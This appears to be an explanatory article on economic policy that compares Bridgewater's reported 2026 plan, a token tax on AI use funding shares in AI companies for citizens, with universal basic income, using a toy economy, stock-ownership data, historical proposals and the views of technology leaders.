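# Bridgewater's plan for public ownership of AI companies compared with universal basic income

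## Wages, profits and two ways to share the gains from AI

People get income mainly by working or by owning things that bring it in. If artificial intelligence (AI) does more of the work, employers may pay out less in wages, and more of what the economy earns may go to the owners of AI companies and of the firms that use their products. This prospect has started a dispute in the United States over whether the government should give the public ownership or income. In October 2026 news emerged that Bridgewater Associates, a large American hedge fund (an investment firm for institutions and wealthy clients), was urging the US government to tax AI use, buy shares in leading AI companies with the proceeds and give the shares to citizens. Those who favor income usually propose a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to every person.

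### A toy economy

Economists divide national income into two parts. The labour share goes to workers as wages, salaries and benefits. The capital share goes to owners of companies, land, buildings, machines and other assets. The two shares add up to 100%, so one can rise only if the other falls.

A hypothetical country of 100 people produces 100 a year. Workers get 60 and owners get 40, so the labour share is 60%. AI then raises output to 120, but total wages fall to 54 because firms need fewer hours of human work or can pay less for them. Owners get the remaining 66. The labour share falls to 45% (54 divided by 120), and the capital share rises from 40% to 55%.

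The country's output has risen by a fifth, but a typical person who lives on wages alone earns a tenth less. Owners' income has risen by 26, of which 20 is new output and 6 was previously paid as wages.

A falling labour share doesn't have to make workers poorer, though. If output had risen to 150 and wages to 67.5, the labour share would also be 45%, but workers would be 12.5% better off. A drop in the labour share can therefore worry people concerned about inequality even when it doesn't worry people concerned about wages.

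The American economists Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) work through something close to the toy case for the whole US economy in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* In the most drastic of their four scenarios, output after three decades is about 35% higher than it would have been without AI, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. Unemployment ends up 2 percentage points higher, and labour force participation 4 points lower. Workers who keep their jobs live as they would have without AI, apart from some extra government services, and those who lose them presumably live worse. Dynan and colleagues don't estimate how likely any of this is, and in their mildest scenario wages and profits grow in step. The scenarios don't show whether AI is actually pushing the labour share down, which is an empirical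 question.

If all 100 people in the toy economy earn the same wage, each loses 0.06 when AI arrives, while the annual income from each 1% of the country's capital rises from 0.40 to 0.66. A worker who owns about 0.23% of the capital therefore breaks even. That is a bit less than a quarter of an equal share, but most Americans own far less stock than that.

### Who owns American shares

In the second quarter of 2026, the wealthiest 10% of US households owned 88% of the stock held by households, the next 40% owned 11%, and the bottom half owned 0.6%, according to Federal Reserve data reported in Liverance's *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5 American Families* (2026). These figures include mutual funds but exclude pensions and retirement accounts. The richest 1% hold 50.9%, worth nearly $33 trillion, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record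 Highs* (2026).

Applying those percentages to the toy economy gives a rough idea of who would gain. In the table, wages are equal and all capital income is split in proportion to how much stock each group of Americans owns.

| Group, by wealth | Share of stock | Income before AI | Income after AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 50 people | 0.6% | 30.2 | 27.4 | −9% |
| Next 40 people | 11% | 28.4 | 28.9 | +2% |
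| Top 10 people | 88% | 41.2 | 63.5 | +54% |

The bottom half of the country loses nearly the full amount of the wage cut, the upper middle roughly breaks even, and almost all the gain goes to the top tenth. These numbers somewhat overstate the problem, because capital income includes rents and the value of living in one's own house, and far more families own a home than a large stock portfolio. Retirement accounts matter too, and Liverance gives a figure of about 82% for the top tenth when they are included. Even so, the distribution would have to be very different for the bottom half to gain.

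The 0.6% figure is uncertain. It comes from the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts*, which combine national balance sheets with a household survey that the Fed runs only every three years. Statisticians extrapolate for the quarters after the latest survey. An earlier release, in the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Bottom 50%*, put the bottom half's share at 1.1% for the first quarter of 2026. The difference between the two figures is not good evidence that poorer households sold half their shares in three months, and the bottom half's share is tiny by either estimate.

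Most families own some stock, but few own much. Beren (2026), in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*, reviews the survey results that the Fed published in October. About 56% of families had stock in any form in 2025, counting funds and retirement accounts, down from 58% in 2022. Only 19% held shares in individual companies directly. Their median holding was $30,000, but the average was $524,300 because a few very large portfolios raised it. If share prices rose by a fifth, the median holder would gain $6,000, while the average gain would be about $105,000.

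AI did not cause this pattern. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the 50th* shows that households between the middle and the top tenth held 21.2% of stock in the third quarter of 2002. Their share had fallen to about 11% by early 2019, well before the current AI boom, and has stayed near that level since. But the boom has made the pattern matter more. Stocks made up a record 33% of American household wealth at the end of 2025, higher than at the peak of the internet bubble in 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026).

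Access is also a problem, because someone who saves through an ordinary stock index fund owns part of a company only after it lists on an exchange. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate by the researchers Trammell and Patel that private firms' share of US corporate capital grew from 8% in 2000 to 19% in 2025. If an AI company does most of its growing before it lists, its early investors get most of the gain.

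### The instruments, and the choices inside them

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every person, with no means test or work requirement. Real proposals often depart from this definition, for example by setting age limits or reducing payments as other income rises.

Citizen shares are company shares that the state buys or takes and then gives to individual citizens to own. A public wealth fund, which the state owns, keeps the shares together on the public's behalf and may pay citizens a dividend. One such plan, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would take half the equity of the most important AI companies as a tax and pay out 5% of the fund's value each year, partly as direct payments to Americans.

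A token is a small unit of text or other data that an AI model reads or produces. Developers commonly charge for the use of their models by the token. A token tax is a tax on this use, which the government can charge per token or as a percentage of what the customer pays.

People arguing about these policies tend to mix up three choices that can be made almost independently: where the money comes from, whether citizens receive an asset or a payment, and who is in control.

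A token tax can fund either share purchases or cash payments. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, the entrepreneur Gabriel Weinberg proposes that the government collect the tax at once, keep the money in a lockbox and decide later how best to support workers whom AI displaces. Of the proposals that Dynan and colleagues survey, one would fund a UBI with a tax on the digital economy and another with taxes on consumption. Governments could also borrow to buy shares, but they would gain only if the shares earned more than the interest on the debt. Or they could ask companies to pay a tax in their own stock instead of cash. *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income* (Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger, 2025) proposes raising people's income from capital by using targeted financial tools to help them save more. This would leave the purchase of shares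 largely to households, and those with little money to spare can't save much.

In a single year, giving people an asset can have the same effect as giving them a payment. Wage earners in the toy economy lost 6. The government could tax owners and pay workers 6 a year in cash, or it could give workers one eleventh of the country's capital, which now brings in 6 a year. The two policies differ when circumstances change. If capital income rises from 66 to 88, the stake pays 8, and if it falls to 44, the stake pays 4, while the fixed cash payment stays at 6. Workers may also be able to sell their stake, which would give them a lump sum now but no income from it later.

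There is no sharp line between owning companies and taxing them. Dynan and colleagues point out that a government that taxes profits already receives a fraction of what businesses earn, so it holds an implicit stake in each of them.

People most often skip the question of who controls the assets. Dynan and colleagues describe two kinds of individual account that both count as public ownership of business. In one, each person gets claims on a state fund, can't trade or borrow against them, and must turn them into a lifelong income in old age. In the other, each person gets shares of a broad index fund on reaching adulthood and may sell them at any time, perhaps with a penalty for early withdrawal. Only the second gives people real control over their wealth, including the freedom to lose it. Even a monthly cash payment, which isn't ownership, leaves the recipient with more to decide than the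 first kind of account does. Someone also has to decide whether a state fund should use its shareholdings to influence companies or stay passive, and, under a plan for citizen shares, who casts the votes that come with the stock.

### Where the two ideas come from

Both ideas are much older than AI. Thomas Paine, the pamphleteer of the American Revolution, combined them in *Agrarian Justice* (1797). He argued that the earth in its natural state belonged to everyone, so a farmer who cleared a field owned the improvement but not the ground, and owed the community rent for the ground. Paine wanted to collect that rent through a tax on estates at death, put it in a national fund and pay it out to rich and poor alike, as a right and not as charity. Everyone would get £15 on turning 21, and £10 a year for life from the age of 50.

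Paine had practical reasons for the lump sum. A young couple with £15 each could buy a cow and some tools and work a few acres. The annual payment was for people too old to make much use of such capital. His plan combined capital and income by giving them to people at different ages.

Thomas Spence, an English radical, thought this far too timid. In *The Rights of Infants*, also from 1797, he proposed that parishes take over the land, rent it out and, every quarter, divide what was left after public expenses equally among all inhabitants, including babies. That is much closer to a modern basic income than anything in Paine, and it rests on common ownership. So even these early proposals don't fit a neat division that pairs shares with ownership and cash with redistribution.

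In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), the British economist James Meade worried that automation would hold down wages and send most income to a few very rich owners, with much of the population reduced to serving them as butlers and kitchen maids. Trade unions could push wages up, but at the risk of putting people out of work. A welfare state could tax the rich and pay the poor, but high taxes would weaken the incentive to work and save. Meade was drawn to what he called a property-owning democracy, in which nearly everyone has a substantial holding of capital as well as a wage. One of his proposals was an inheritance tax that would encourage the rich to leave their property to many people who had little. He also wanted the state to own capital, as a public wealth fund does today, and distribute the profits to all citizens as a "social dividend".

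Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott, two American law professors, made the modern case for the lump sum in *The Stakeholder Society* (1999). Every American who finished high school would receive $80,000 as a young adult, to spend on college, a house, a business or anything else. A 2% annual tax on wealth above a threshold would pay for it at first, and recipients who could afford it would repay the stake with interest at death. The grant was cash, not stock, but Ackerman and Alstott meant it as capital, a sum large enough to change the course of someone's life. A cautious recipient could invest it at 5% and draw $4,000 a year as a small basic income. Turning a basic income into a lump sum is harder, since few banks will lend a 21-year-old $80,000 against future monthly payments from the government.

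## Bridgewater's case for giving citizens shares in AI companies

Like Ackerman and Alstott, Bridgewater wants to give Americans capital, but as company shares instead of a cash grant. Bridgewater manages more than $100 billion. Greg Jensen, the managing chief investment officer, and Nir Bar Dea, the chief executive, have made most of the firm's case in public.

### From a research paper to talks in Washington

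On August 4, 2026, Jensen, Bar Dea and their colleagues Danny DeBois and Alexa Rozario published *Our Thoughts on What Is Likely the Most Important Policy Decision of Our Lifetime*. According to the summary in Bridgewater's *Research & Insights*, they argued that AI would reach its full potential only if policymakers acted immediately to reduce the risks of widespread social disruption and catastrophic accidents. On August 14, Bar Dea and Jensen published a guest essay in the New York Times, partly about whether AI's benefits would be broadly shared. On August 27, the firm released an interview in which the two discussed regulation and how to prepare for displacement, the loss of jobs or earnings to AI.

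The plan to give citizens shares became news on October 5, two months after the paper, when the New York Post reported that Bridgewater had held informal talks about its ideas with policymakers from both parties. The trade publications Hedgeweek and HedgeCo.Net summarized the story the next day, in *Bridgewater calls for AI tax and public ownership to spread benefits* and *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI "Token Tax"* (2026). The two accounts agree closely, but both rely on the Post, so they count as a single secondhand source for the details of the plan.

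Neither publication gives the title of the paper behind the proposals. HedgeCo.Net describes it as a recent paper by Jensen, Bar Dea and other senior executives that called for immediate policy action. The August 4 paper fits that description better than anything else in *Artificial Intelligence*, Bridgewater's list of its work on the subject, so it is almost certainly the one the press meant. Some details in the news stories may not be in the paper, because they could have come from interviews or from the talks in Washington.

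The talks, which HedgeCo.Net calls lobbying, are informal and far from producing a bill. In October the site left open whether the ideas would find sponsors in Congress or "remain a thought experiment". Jensen and Bar Dea have continued to make their case publicly, most recently in an October 26 essay in The Economist that responded to people who doubt the need for new AI rules.

### How the plan would work

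The government would first charge a 35% token tax on AI use. If the rate applies to the customer's bill, a business that pays an AI provider $1 million a year would owe another $350,000. The government would then use the revenue to buy shares in leading AI companies and give those shares to citizens.

Bridgewater estimates that the tax could raise as much as $600 billion "by 2030", in Hedgeweek's words. Neither trade publication says whether this means $600 billion in a single year or a total through 2030. A 35% tax would need about $1.7 trillion of taxable AI spending to raise $600 billion in one year. If the figure is a total for the four years from 2027 to 2030, the tax would raise an average of $150 billion a year, which would require about $430 billion of annual spending. "As much as" also suggests that the figure is the top of a range. Whether the tax could raise either amount depends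 on how fast AI use grows and how customers respond to the tax.

On either reading, the government would become a very big buyer. *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*, a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, cites a projection of close to $600 billion in AI-related investment in the United States in 2026. Bridgewater's estimate is about as large as that year's projected investment.

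The money would also arrive late. Suppose that taxable spending on AI starts at $100 billion and doubles every year. A 35% tax would raise $35 billion in the first year and $280 billion in the fourth, which is more than half of the four-year total of $525 billion. Share prices move much sooner, because investors pay today for the profits they expect later. The government would therefore do most of its buying after prices already reflected the expected boom. Citizens could still earn an ordinary return on stock, but they would miss much of the gain that made early investors rich. To buy sooner, the government would have to borrow.

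Jensen and Bar Dea argue for starting early because AI's disruptive effects could become considerably harder to deal with once the technology is more deeply embedded in businesses and society, Hedgeweek reports. How much harm a delay would do depends partly on whether Bar Dea's forecast of displacement is right.

### Why shares and not a basic income

Jensen gives two reasons for preferring shares to a UBI. One is that direct ownership lets people participate more in the economy than government cash payments do. Shareholders' income can grow with the companies, as the payout on the workers' stake did in the toy economy, and raising it doesn't require a new law.

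How much citizens would share in the growth of AI depends on the size of their stake. If the leading AI companies were worth $15 trillion in total, $600 billion would buy 4% of them. That would give citizens a small share of the growth and hardly change the concentration of ownership. A larger stake would require a higher tax or many more years of buying.

His other reason is that shares give politicians less control over how and when people benefit. Legislators decide the size of a basic income, when it starts and who gets it, and they can change all of that in a later budget. Once someone owns a share, the company pays them the dividend. To take the share back, legislators would have to confiscate it or tax it away, and voters would probably notice that more than a basic income that fails to keep up with prices.

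This protection begins only once people receive the shares. Before that, politicians would set the tax rate, choose the companies and decide who counts as a recipient, and they could stop the purchases in any year. So the argument is stronger for shares people already hold than for shares they expect to get. Judging how well it holds up in practice requires looking at the record of existing funds and benefits.

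Another possible reason, which neither trade publication attributes to Jensen, is that the shares would work a bit like insurance. Shares in AI companies are likely to do best if AI takes over a lot of human work, which is also when workers would most need another income. If AI disappoints, the shares would do badly, but most people would still have their wages. The insurance would be imperfect because AI could replace many workers while competition between AI companies keeps their profits low.

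### Taxing AI work like human work

Bridgewater also argues that AI work shouldn't have a tax advantage over human work. This argument for the tax would apply even if the government spent the revenue on something else.

An employer who pays a salary of $100,000 also owes 7.65% in payroll tax, which funds Social Security and Medicare, so the employee costs $107,650. If an AI provider charges $100,000 for the same work, the employer owes no payroll tax. Even if the AI does the job slightly worse, at a cost of $5,000 to the employer, choosing the AI still saves $2,650. Without the payroll tax, the human would have kept the job.

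That reasoning supports some tax on AI, but not obviously a 35% tax. A tax matching the employer's payroll tax would be 7.65%, and Weinberg proposes a 10% surcharge on roughly this basis. Employees pay another 7.65% from their wages, so a tax matching both halves would be 15.3%.

Counting income tax brings the tax on labor much closer to Bridgewater's rate. A single person with no children and a salary of $100,000 owes about $13,000 in federal income tax. Adding both halves of the payroll tax brings the total to about $28,500, which is 26% of the $107,650 the job costs the employer. A 35% tax on a $100,000 AI bill would be $35,000, also 26% of the total cost of $135,000. The match could be a coincidence, since neither trade publication explains how Bridgewater chose its rate.

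However, the comparison overstates the fair tax rate. An AI provider already pays corporate tax on its profits, and its staff pay income tax on their salaries. If the comparison counts income tax on the human side, it should count those taxes on the AI side too, and the fair rate would then be below 35%.

Hedgeweek adds that the revenue could go to cutting taxes on workers and supporting people who lose their jobs to automation. Any money spent this way would not be available for shares. Federal payroll taxes bring in roughly $1.7 trillion a year. If all the revenue from the token tax went to cutting them, $150 billion a year would reduce them by less than a tenth, and $600 billion a year would reduce them by about a third.

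The aims also conflict because cutting payroll tax would narrow the tax gap between human and AI work. A lower token tax could then close the gap, but it would raise less money to buy shares. A government that cared only about equal treatment might tax AI modestly, cut taxes on wages, and never buy any stock.

Dividing shares equally among the whole population gives very little to the minority who have just lost their jobs, so there is a good case for setting some of the money aside for them. But someone would then have to decide who counts as displaced by AI, how much they get and for how long, and Jensen wants to take those decisions away from politicians.

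### What the plan leaves open

Neither trade publication specifies which companies count as leading, which citizens qualify, whether they may sell their shares or who votes the shares. The policy would be quite different depending on these details.

The plan could cover only the few companies that build the most capable AI models, or it could also include the makers of AI chips and the owners of data centers. Either choice would leave out ordinary businesses that use AI to cut their wage bills, and these businesses may end up with a lot of the profit. In Bridgewater's *A Critical Time for AI* (2026), a recording from a quarterly call, Jensen named competition from cheaper models as a risk to revenue growth at the leading AI laboratories. If competition makes AI cheap, an insurer that needs half as many claims staff could gain more than the company whose model it uses, and citizens would own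 no shares in the insurer.

The leading AI companies may also change. A government that bought shares in the leading internet companies in early 2000 would have owned shares in AOL and Yahoo but not Google, which went public in 2004. If a leading AI company isn't publicly traded, its shares have no daily market price, so officials would have to negotiate a price with the company or its investors.

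Who gets shares depends partly on when the government hands them out. If it does so once, a child born the next day gets nothing. If it does so every year, older people build up more than younger ones, and the tax has to continue as long as the handouts do. Paine proposed paying everyone at the same age, which avoids both inequalities. Limiting shares to citizens would also exclude around 13 million lawful permanent residents, who can lose their jobs to AI like anyone else.

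The right to sell the shares may matter most. If people can sell at once, many who are short of money will, and for them the plan becomes a cash grant that takes more paperwork. If they can't sell, the shares provide income only through dividends, which many fast-growing companies don't pay, so someone who loses a job may be unable to use them to pay the rent.

Jensen's two reasons conflict on this point. People who sell their shares no longer participate in the growth of AI companies, which is a reason to restrict sales. But if politicians restrict sales, they decide when people may benefit. Bridgewater therefore has to accept some loss of participation or some political control.

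While the government holds the shares, it could vote them, which would give politicians influence over the companies. Once the shares pass to citizens, tens of millions of people would have a few votes each, and most small shareholders don't vote. Their votes may have little effect anyway in a company whose founder keeps control. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes because he holds special shares with ten votes each. Scattered minority shareholdings would therefore do little to reduce the concentration of power in a few AI companies, which Bridgewater worries about along with the concentration of wealth.

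### The 2025 children's accounts as a vehicle

The United States already has a system for giving people stock. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law that President Trump signed on July 4, 2025, created investment accounts for children, known as Trump accounts. The Treasury puts $1,000 into the account of each eligible newborn, and families can add up to $5,000 a year. The law specifies how Trump accounts handle most of the questions that press coverage of Bridgewater's plan leaves open.

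| | Bridgewater's plan | Children's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| What people own | Shares in leading AI companies | Funds that track a broad index of US shares, with fees of at most 0.1% a year |
| Who gets the public money | Citizens | Citizens born from 2025 through 2028 |
| When they can use it | Not specified | From the year they turn 18, mostly under the rules for retirement accounts |
| Who votes the shares | Not specified | The fund manager |
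| Where the public money comes from | Token tax | The general federal budget |

The accounts are a promising way to distribute wealth to many people at once. The law allows governments and charities to pay into the accounts of whole groups of children, such as everyone born in a particular year. In December 2025 the computer entrepreneur Michael Dell and his wife Susan pledged $6.25 billion, enough to give 25 million children $250 each. A government could distribute revenue from a token tax in the same way, without creating a new kind of account.

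It couldn't use them to buy AI companies alone, however. The law excludes funds that track a single industry, so Congress would have to change it, or Bridgewater would have to accept a fund that covers the whole stock market. The broad fund has considerable advantages. It would include companies that use AI, such as an insurer that needs fewer claims staff, as well as those that develop it. It would also add new leading companies as they go public and grow, so officials wouldn't have to choose them. But if the gains from AI went mainly to a few developers, people would receive less of them through a broad fund than through one that held only AI companies.

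The bigger mismatch is age, because the accounts are for children and most of the people who could lose a job to AI in the next few years are adults. A child born in 2026 can't withdraw the money until 2044. The public deposit is also small. With a return of 5% a year after inflation, $1,000 grows to about $2,400 in 18 years. Bridgewater's plan would need accounts for adults, much larger deposits and probably a way for people to withdraw money after losing a job.

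The accounts also show how far ownership limits political control. Legislators decided that a baby born on January 1, 2025 would get $1,000 from the Treasury and one born the day before would not, and they can let the deposits end after 2028. But taking back money already in a child's account would be much harder. The shares Bridgewater proposes would have about the same protection.

### The charge of self-interest

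Jensen was an early investor in OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose shares the government might buy. Bridgewater also invests in AI, and Jensen oversees the firm's AIA Labs, which uses AI to invest. HedgeCo.Net reports that observers quoted by the Post thought Bridgewater might benefit if AI adoption were smoother and less contested. Critics also questioned whether compulsory government purchases of AI shares would amount to more public support for the industry.

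How far this is true depends on who sells the shares. If the government pays $100 billion for existing shares in a company worth $1 trillion, it gets 10% of the company, and the money goes to the investors who sell, possibly including early ones like Jensen. If it instead buys $100 billion of new shares from the company, the added cash makes the company worth $1.1 trillion, and the public owns 9.1% of it. The tax revenue pays for data centers and research. Either way, such a large purchase would probably push up the share price, benefiting existing shareholders. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* wouldn't have this effect, because the companies would hand over equity as a tax and their owners would get nothing in return.

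The paper's timing works against Bridgewater. On July 28, a week before it came out, Jensen said on the quarterly call that the leading AI laboratories would soon face a shortage of capital. If the government bought hundreds of billions of dollars of their shares, they could raise money more easily.

Jensen may be sincerely worried about AI even if he stands to profit from the policy. In a note to clients on July 27, he and his fellow investment chiefs wrote that regulation had a crucial role in preventing harm but could destabilize AI investment by reducing the return on capital, according to Reuters. So they were calling for rules that they thought could cost AI investors money. Jensen's Bridgewater profile, *Greg Jensen*, mentions charitable work on the safe development of AI. He told a podcast on September 11 that, judging by history, people wouldn't act until AI started killing someone,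 according to *桥水基金高管：或许要“闹出人命后”人类才会出手遏制AI* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Eastmoney that also notes his early investments in the field.

Bridgewater replies that it would be subject to the taxes and regulations it recommends. Its proposed rules include extra supervision for companies with more than about 5% of US or global AI computing capacity, similar to the supervision of the most important banks. They also include regular government interviews with AI laboratory staff about safety. A hedge fund is unlikely to reach that threshold or to be a main target of those interviews, so the token tax is the proposal most likely to cost Bridgewater money.

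The reply would be stronger with figures. Bridgewater would pay the token tax on the AI it uses, but the tax could be small compared with any gain on its AI shares. Outsiders can't compare the two using the firm's published views, and Bridgewater warns that its actual investment positions "may, and often will" differ from its research conclusions. If Congress took up the plan, it could ask the firm and its executives to disclose what they own, and it could set rules on whose shares the government buys and at what price.

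## The case for regular cash payments

Technology leaders disagree about sending people cash, so Bridgewater's plan is at odds with only some of them. Elon Musk wants the Treasury to send people checks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, would consider a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spent years promoting cash payments and now prefers some form of collective ownership, which puts him closer to Bridgewater than to Musk.

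### Musk's "universal high income"

Musk runs Tesla and SpaceX, and SpaceX owns his AI business. On April 17, 2026, he wrote on X that "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" was the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI, according to The Washington Times (2026). The American Bazaar (2026) reported that he wrote in June that it would be better to send people money directly from the Treasury. He told The Economist much the same in July.

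A basic income is meant to cover necessities, but Musk expects AI and robots to produce so much that everyone could have a high income. *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on September 29, beside President Trump at the White House, Musk called this "age of abundance" the most likely outcome. He also said everyone would get better medical care than he himself gets now. When a reporter objected that people without jobs wouldn't get it, Musk replied that jobs have always changed.

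Musk has said much less about how to pay for the payments. Barrington (2026), in *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington*, notes that he has given no amount, eligibility rules, source of funds, timetable or bill. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), the interviewer asked where the revenue would come from, and Musk answered that the government could simply create the money. He defines inflation as the ratio of money to goods and services. If output grows faster than the money supply, prices fall, so he thinks deflation will be the problem.

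The logic is fine, but it requires much faster growth than the US economy usually achieves. Paying 340 million Americans $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year. If the government created all of that money, it would add roughly 18% to a money supply of about $23 trillion. By Musk's formula, output would have to grow by about 18% that year to keep prices level, and it usually grows by 2% or 3%. Consumer prices were still rising by 3.4% when Musk was predicting deflation, according to Barrington. Karl Widerquist, a philosopher who has written about basic income for decades, calls the prediction possible but "wishful thinking" in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* (2026).

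Deflation would also hurt borrowers. The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy* explains that falling prices make debts harder to repay. If prices and wages fell by 20%, a $300,000 mortgage would be as hard to repay as a $375,000 mortgage is now.

Creating money also doesn't change who owns the robots. People would spend their checks on what the robots make, the companies' owners would collect the money, and the Treasury would have to create more the following month. Taxing the owners would recover some of that money. Musk says he is fine with paying "trillions in tax", according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, but he also expects money and taxes to be irrelevant within ten years, and he hasn't proposed a tax to fund the checks.

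He isn't against wider ownership either. Asked in the same interview about giving people a share in the gains, he said he had taken SpaceX public partly so that ordinary people could own a piece of it. But people have to buy those shares. When the interviewer asked about distributing shares to Americans, perhaps through the new children's accounts, he talked about how much tax he pays.

### Amodei's conditions and Altman's change of mind

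Amodei's first proposals in his June 2026 essay are better data on job losses and incentives for companies to keep people employed (Fortune, 2026). If AI still reduced the demand for labor permanently and on a large scale, he thinks many workers would probably need long-term income support. He suggests a basic income as one way to provide it, which the government could fund by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax (quoted in Knight, 2026). This is more specific than anything Musk has said about funding, though Amodei gives no tax rates.

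Amodei's company, Anthropic, hasn't chosen between cash and ownership. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which has the same title as his essay, lists basic income, sovereign wealth models and ways of sharing equity as possible responses to unprecedented unemployment. Anthropic says it is less certain of the right answers in this area.

Altman's views have changed more, but he never supported cash alone. In 2016, when he ran the startup investor Y Combinator, he began work on a trial that eventually paid 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), he proposed an American Equity Fund. Large companies would pay 2.5% of their market value into it each year in shares, landowners would pay a land tax, and adults would receive both money and stock.

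In May 2024, Sam Altman suggested "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get a share of the computing power behind a future AI model. People could use their share, resell it or donate it, he says in Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*. Someone who needed to pay rent would have to sell their share, so they would in effect get a cash payment of unpredictable size. The share would be worth less if computing became cheap, which AI companies are trying to achieve.

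On April 6, 2026, OpenAI released a 13-page policy paper calling for higher taxes on companies (Angelo, 2026). The paper also proposed a public wealth fund. On April 30, Altman told Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, that he no longer believed in universal basic income as much as he once did. The Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years* gives his main reason, that cash alone won't deal with inequality and concentrated wealth. In a critical essay on Altman's and Musk's ideas, Weeks quotes him as saying that a fixed payment "does not get at what we're really going to need". He now wants collective ownership of computing power, company shares or something else, a position people sometimes call universal basic wealth.

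Part of his complaint is that the payment would be fixed. A payment that grew with the economy would avoid that problem, but it wouldn't change who owns the AI companies, so the rest of his complaint would still apply.

Other prominent people in technology favor public ownership. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla has suggested taking a 10% stake in every publicly traded company for the public. *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, an essay from Senator Sanders's office, cites OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters of public wealth funds and quotes Musk on sending people checks. Some advocates of basic income claim Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as an ally, but they don't quote him. Musk is the only one of these leaders who clearly puts regular cash payments first.

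### Freedom, rent and the reasons for an income

According to Knight, the AI leaders who support a basic income want it to keep up demand for goods and preserve political stability. Le Monde's *Universal basic income, the utopian idea resurging in Silicon Valley* (2026) asks whether they share the motives of the philosophers and economists who championed the idea. They mostly don't seem to. The best-known philosophical defense of a basic income is about freedom and does not depend on AI.

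In *Basic Income* (2017), the Belgian scholars Philippe Van Parijs and Yannick Vanderborght argue that people need the means to choose how they live as well as the legal right to do so. A basic income continues when someone finds work, so people can accept a job that pays little but teaches them something. They can also turn down a miserable job, because the income imposes no duty to work. Someone with $3,000 in savings and rent of $1,500 a month can cover the rent for two months while holding out for a better job. With a basic income of $1,200 a month, the same savings last ten months. An employer who wants that worker then has to offer more money or better conditions.

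The employer could also automate the job. The power to refuse work helps people most when employers need them, and the fear is that AI will end that need. A high enough basic income would still keep these workers out of poverty, but it would do less for their bargaining power than Van Parijs and Vanderborght hoped.

The argument about timing is probably more important to someone who has just lost a job, because rent is due every month. Scott Santens, an American basic income campaigner who founded the Income To Support All Foundation, warned in a January 2026 essay on resilience in the age of AI that a society becomes brittle when people feel that one bad month can ruin them. Shares are a poor source of monthly income. At a dividend yield of about 1%, roughly what large American companies pay, it takes $1.2 million of stock to produce $1,000 a month. Anyone with less has to sell shares to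 cover the rent, and a person who has just lost a job can't wait for a good price.

Cash is also easier for recipients to manage. Shareholders have to decide whether and when to sell, and what to hold instead, and people who have never owned stock are the most likely to choose badly or pay for bad advice. This advantage is smaller if people hold a cheap index fund by default, since that takes little skill, at least until they need the money.

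With a basic income, people also don't have to prove that AI caused their loss. If an insurer replaced its call center with AI, the call center's staff could probably prove this. The owner of the café across the street, who loses half the lunchtime customers, would have a harder time, and a graduate whom the insurer would have hired next year could not show that they had lost a job. A program for displaced workers would need rules for all three cases, while a basic income would pay them all. Because a basic income goes to everyone, most of the money would go to people who have lost nothing, although the government could take much of it back from the better-off in tax.

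The payment could also rise as wages fell if it were set as a share of output. Van Parijs and Vanderborght use a quarter of output per person as an illustrative level for a basic income. In the toy economy, where AI raised output from 100 to 120, that rule would raise the payment from 0.25 to 0.30 per person. Each worker's wage fell by 0.06, so the increase would make up all but 0.01 of the loss if owners paid the extra tax. The increase would cost 5 in total, and owners' income rose by 26. The higher payment would need no new law, which answers Bridgewater's point that only shareholders' income grows without one. But if wages fell and output didn't rise, the payment wouldn't rise either.

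### Who made the gains

Advocates also argue that people are owed the money. Van Parijs and Vanderborght think that most of what anyone earns depends on technology, capital and institutions inherited from earlier generations. People who happen to hold good jobs or valuable assets receive far more of this inheritance than others, and a basic income gives everyone a fair share of it. Paine made a similar argument about land in its natural state.

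In a June 2026 essay, *A tax system built on labor is a tax system built on a melting glacier*, Santens argues that a dividend from AI is not charity, because AI companies trained their models on what the public wrote and the public funded much of the science behind them. He also calls the dividend a return on productivity. Pay rose along with productivity from the end of the Second World War to the mid-1970s. In *Universal Basic Income Is Your Productivity Dividend*, he argues that workers have since stopped receiving the gains through wages, so they must receive them another way.

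This is a good argument for giving the public a claim on the wealth, but it supports shares just as well as cash. Van Parijs and Vanderborght argue specifically for an income because freedom matters throughout life. Someone who gets capital at 21 and loses it by 25 has given up security they would have had at 50, and a monthly payment prevents this. They recognize that this is somewhat paternalistic, since it stops young people from taking all the money at once. A fund that people could never sell would give similar protection.

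### A basic income paid for by ownership

Santens argues that people can both own AI companies and receive cash. In the June essay he proposes that every company with more than $100 million in revenue or value issue new shares equal to 1.5% of its value each year and give them to a public fund. The fund would sell the shares gradually over the following year, about 1/250 of the total each trading day, and divide the proceeds equally among Americans. He calls this a faucet, in contrast to the giant pile of stock that other plans would build.

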